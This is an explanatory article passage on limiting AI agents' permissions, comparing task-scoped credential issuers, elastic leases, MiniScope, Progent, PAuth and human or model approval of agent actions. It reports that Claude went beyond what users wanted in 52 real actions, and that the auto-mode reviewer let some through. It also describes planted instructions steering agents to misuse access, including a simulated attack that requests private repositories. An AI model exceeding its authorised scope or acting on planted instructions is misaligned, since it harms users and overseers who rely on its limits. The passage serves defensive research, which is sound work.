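OWASP's list for non-human identities fits crm-sync most closely. Its first entry is improper offboarding, which means failing to remove an account that is no longer needed. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that OWASP justified the list with real break-ins, including those at Microsoft and the Internet Archive in 2024. Although the list isn't mainly about agents, it applies here because crm-sync had the same faults before anyone connected an agent to it.

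Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for the rest. Still, Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company that sells protection against excessive agency, says in OWASP's announcement that votes and incidents agree most clearly on this risk (OWASP, 2026).

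Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because the agent generates it anew each time. His first point may apply to agents that maintain software, but it doesn't justify giving a support agent access to the finance director's mailbox. His second point is true of behavior, but an administrator can remove a permission without predicting how an agent would have used it.

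Prediction matters more when deciding what to allow. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. The support agent is an easy case because its manager could list the three operations it needs. A general assistant is harder, and the Singapore report proposes adjusting permissions as the task changes. NIST has not given its own answer. Its paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the project as planned in November 2026. If the project goes ahead, it should produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

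Governments have mostly issued recommendations too. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as a baseline requirement in the frameworks they reviewed, but "not yet an enforceable regulation." The strictest advice they cite comes from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which tells companies not to let agents use administrator privileges. Older laws can still apply, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to protect personal data regardless of which program reads it.

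Salesforce's protocols, updated on June 30, 2026, apply to outside agents that use its APIs. An agent must limit its access to the minimum its function requires, and its developer must not disguise which application is connecting. Agents must not share credentials, and they "should" use ones assigned specifically to them, which leaves some room for exceptions. An outside agent with crm-sync's 32 excess authorities would break the minimum-access rule. But the software wouldn't stop it, because Salesforce's integration license still lets a customer give an account nearly every permission an administrator has.

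## Granting permissions task by task

After the repair, the hypothetical support agent has only the three permissions in its intended scope, but it doesn't need all three for every task. As an agent's job grows, more of its permissions go unused in any one task. If the company later lets the support agent correct customers' contact details and close resolved cases, it will need five permissions in total.

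| Task | Permissions the task needs | Unneeded, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a case | read cases | 4 |
| Draft a reply | read cases, read contacts, create drafts | 2 |
| Correct contact details | read contacts, update contacts | 3 |
| Close a resolved case | read cases, update cases | 3 |

An administrator can't remove any of the five permissions, because each is necessary for some task. But when the agent only has to summarize a case, it can still change a customer's contact details, and instructions planted in the case could make it do so. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task is too large for most of them.

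Companies let employees keep broader permissions than any single task needs because nobody has time to change a person's permissions for each one. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and adjust the agent's permissions.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

Software separate from the agent's model, often called an issuer, grants the permissions. When an employee assigns a task, the issuer works out which permissions the task needs and creates a short-lived credential with only those permissions. The tool's code uses that credential, and the database refuses any request the credential doesn't cover. Some platforms already offer suitable credentials. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

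The model can't do this job safely itself, for the same reason that a system prompt can't replace a limit on permissions. Yet *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that all four popular agents it tested ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that processes input.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design in which the program that runs a coding agent sets a permission limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Text planted in a repository therefore can't influence the limit.

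The issuer also has to revoke permissions. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege for as long as an agent is in use. If an issuer made the right decision for every task but never revoked anything, the agent would gradually accumulate over-broad access like crm-sync's.

### A test on 600 office tasks

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much access an issuer could remove. The data came from Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which also introduced the design. The dataset has 600 synthetic tasks for six departments of a fictional company, and each task is labeled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. The riskiest permissions count for 3 points each, the middle group for 2 and the safest for 1, for a total of 31.

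The design has three layers. Fixed limits cap the permissions that each department's agents can have. A classifier then predicts from a task's description which permissions the task needs. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks. Finally, rules ban certain combinations of permissions, such as reading the company database and making web requests, except in departments whose work requires both. Noyan tested the design on the other 100 tasks and compared it with an agent that always has all 15 permissions.

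| Layers in use | Risk-weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from the classifier. It also removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under department limits. This is a stronger comparison than the one with an agent that has all 15 permissions, since many companies already limit permissions by role.

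The measure counts every permission removed, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. A better sign of the classifier's accuracy is that, of the average 4.89 points it left per task, only 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 points on average, so even a perfect classifier could have removed no more than about 86%. The classifier came close to that limit, but partly by removing permissions that tasks needed.

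The denials are a serious problem. Before the experiment, Noyan decided the system would be fit for use only if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. The classifier alone did so in 21%. With 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, so chance doesn't explain the failure. At a help desk that handles 200 requests a day, a 21% rate would mean 42 tasks a day that stop or need someone to approve more access.

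A larger model didn't solve this. At the same settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples instead of training, denied needed permissions in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%. The small model granted unnecessary ones in 23%. Noyan also required an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be needed, averaged across the 15 types. No setting of either model met both requirements.

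Some of the errors come from the permissions themselves. "Read the database" covers both harmless and confidential records, and it accounted for 34% of the remaining unnecessary risk. Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity. In another trial, a fixed list determined which tasks could send email outside the company. This reduced denials from 21% to 18% and improved precision. Companies could use such a rule for permissions to send, where a mistake is especially harmful.

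The rules against certain permission combinations removed nothing more because the classifier never granted a banned combination. When Noyan turned the classifier off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the banned pair and lost one only because their department had both. Noyan therefore recommends applying the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

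All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker manipulated the task description. This is a particular danger for a support agent, because if the description includes the customer's email, an outsider can influence the agent's permissions. The invented company should give the classifier only the employee's request. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so its accuracy in a new one is unknown.

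### Elastic least privilege

Noyan's classifier sets an agent's permissions once, before the agent starts, but its needs may change during the task. For example, a coding assistant fixing a failed build needs only read access to the code until it finds the fault, and then it needs write access. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege for such cases.

The agent always has a small set of permissions, its baseline. It can request more within an envelope that its owner sets in advance. A ceiling forbids some permissions and combinations outright, including the combination of all three properties in Meta's rule of two. Each additional permission is a temporary lease, and each minute of the lease draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent returns to its baseline when its leases expire or the budget runs out.

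Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost is:

cost per minute = 1/(1 − φ) × total weight of the leased permissions

The weights are again 1 to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated. If several combinations are forbidden, the system uses the largest share.

In the paper's example, the coding assistant's baseline lets it read public issues. Outsiders can write those issues, so the session has one of the three properties in the rule of two. φ is therefore 1/3, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. A lease to read the code in a public repository has a weight of 1, so it uses 1.5 units per minute.

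Permission to write to the same repository adds a second property, because the agent can now publish. This raises φ to 2/3 and the multiplier to 3, so the two leases together cost 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units per minute. With an administrative permission instead of the write permission, they would cost 3 × (1 + 9), or 30, although the ceiling in this example forbids administrative changes. The system refuses any request that would add the third property, because φ would then equal 1 and the cost would be infinite.

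At these rates, an agent uses less of its budget if it waits to lease a permission until it needs it. If the assistant leased both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would use 240 of its 600 units. In the example, it leases only the read permission for six minutes, adds the write permission for six more and then gives up both. This uses 93 units, including a surcharge that raises the second stage from 12 to 14 units per minute. The budget refills at 5 units per minute, which is faster than a single read lease uses it, so that lease alone doesn't reduce the budget.

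Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. The surcharge raises the rate from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, and the agent's budget can't cover a ninth repository. It keeps access to the other eight for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. That is easily long enough to copy them, so the ceiling, which blocks publication, is the more important protection.

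This proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it, and no real agent has worked under these prices. A model might ignore the prices, although labels showing a tool's privilege did influence models' choices in the simulation described earlier. The ceiling and budget would apply even then, but only if every credential the agent can reach goes through the issuer. The token the agent found at PocketOS would have bypassed both.

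### Four systems compared

Researchers have built other systems that narrow an agent's access during a task, some more precisely than others. Suppose an employee asks the invented agent to refund a $48 shipping charge on order 1042.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers its planned calls. It computes this set from each service's documentation, and the user approves any new scopes. But a scope that allows refunds still lets the agent refund any order by any amount.

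*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent can use and what inputs it can give them, so a rule could allow only a $48 refund for order 1042. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program, a logical solver, compares each revision with the existing rules. Revisions that only remove access take effect immediately, but any that add access need approval.

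*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, in which the receiving servers check the agent's requests. Each server uses its own language model to work out from the user's task which call to expect, including values that depend on other servers. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $400, with a signature the agent can't forge, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but not $101.

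| System | What it restricts | What writes the policy | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | OAuth scopes | software, from service documentation; the user approves | 18–60% of requests needed confirmation in a simulation; no attacks tested |
| Progent | tools and their inputs | a language model; additions need approval | successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another |
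| PAuth | exact calls and values | each server's language model, from the user's task | accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls |

AgenTRIM, a fourth system, also restricts an agent's tools, but Surapani and colleagues give no figures from its tests in their review.

The results can't be used to rank the systems, because each test measured something different. Progent has the most direct evidence that narrower permissions stop attacks on working agents. In its main tests, however, Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every addition automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the whole reduction came from the rules the language model wrote. On the first benchmark, the initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every addition, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, so careful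 review might be practical.

PAuth's perfect score assumes that the user's task is unambiguous, that the servers' models translate it correctly, and that the user reviews the task before submitting it. The method suits "transfer $100 to Bob" much better than "sort out this complaint," which doesn't specify the calls or values a server should expect. In Sharma and colleagues' design, a server asks the user about any unexpected call, so vague tasks would probably produce many questions. Every service the agent uses would also have to adopt the system.

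MiniScope needs much less cooperation because it uses scopes that services already offer. But it defines the smallest set of scopes as the one that allows the fewest API operations, so deleting a message counts the same as reading one. The count of crm-sync's permissions had the same weakness. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one smallest set. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorize 24 of the 37 operations, so the choice between scopes matters.

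Zhu and colleagues also used their software to check connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six with more access than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete email even though its interface advertised only reading. The companies may have changed these connectors since 2025, but a customer can compare the access a connector requests with the functions it offers before connecting it.

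None of these systems reliably prevents an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent drafting a reply has to read the customer's contact record, and a planted instruction could lead it to put too much of that record in the draft. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should also measure how often such systems deny legitimate requests and how much work they create for users. A system that stops every attack could still be a poor choice for a busy support desk if it blocks too many legitimate requests or creates too much work for staff.

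### Asking a person instead

A company can instead give an agent broad access and have a person approve each risky action. This requires no classifier or new kind of credential, and the person may know things that aren't in the task description, but people approve almost every request. MiniScope and Progent also depend on people when an agent needs more access.

The 93% approval rate for Anthropic's coding agent, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by John Hughes. The post doesn't give the number of prompts, the period they cover or the share that were dangerous. It also introduces a feature that replaces the prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasize their weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

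For the August article, Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands, which approval rates can't show. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

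The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer protecting a company's live database might be more careful. But the decline over a session suggests that the number of prompts is part of the problem, and an employee who supervises an agent all day will see far more than 50.

Auto mode, the feature Anthropic was promoting, uses a language model to review actions instead. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic reported that auto mode let 17% of them through, usually because it classified the action as dangerous but also, wrongly, as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review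 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Like human approval, auto mode leaves the agent's credential unchanged. If the reviewing model misses a command, the command runs with the credential's full permissions. Narrower credentials would limit the damage from those mistakes, but only if they don't cause too many new prompts. At the denial rate in Noyan's test, about one task in five would need a person to approve more access, and that person might soon stop reading the requests.

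People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic. Some presumably rejected a plan because they disliked it, not because they spotted a danger, but they had evidently considered it. In the simulated attack on the coding assistant, Parkinson and colleagues combine the requests that exceed the agent's budget into a single question. The agent's owner sees that an agent assigned to summarize public issues is asking to read 22 private repositories, which is much easier to recognize as suspicious than 22 separate prompts.
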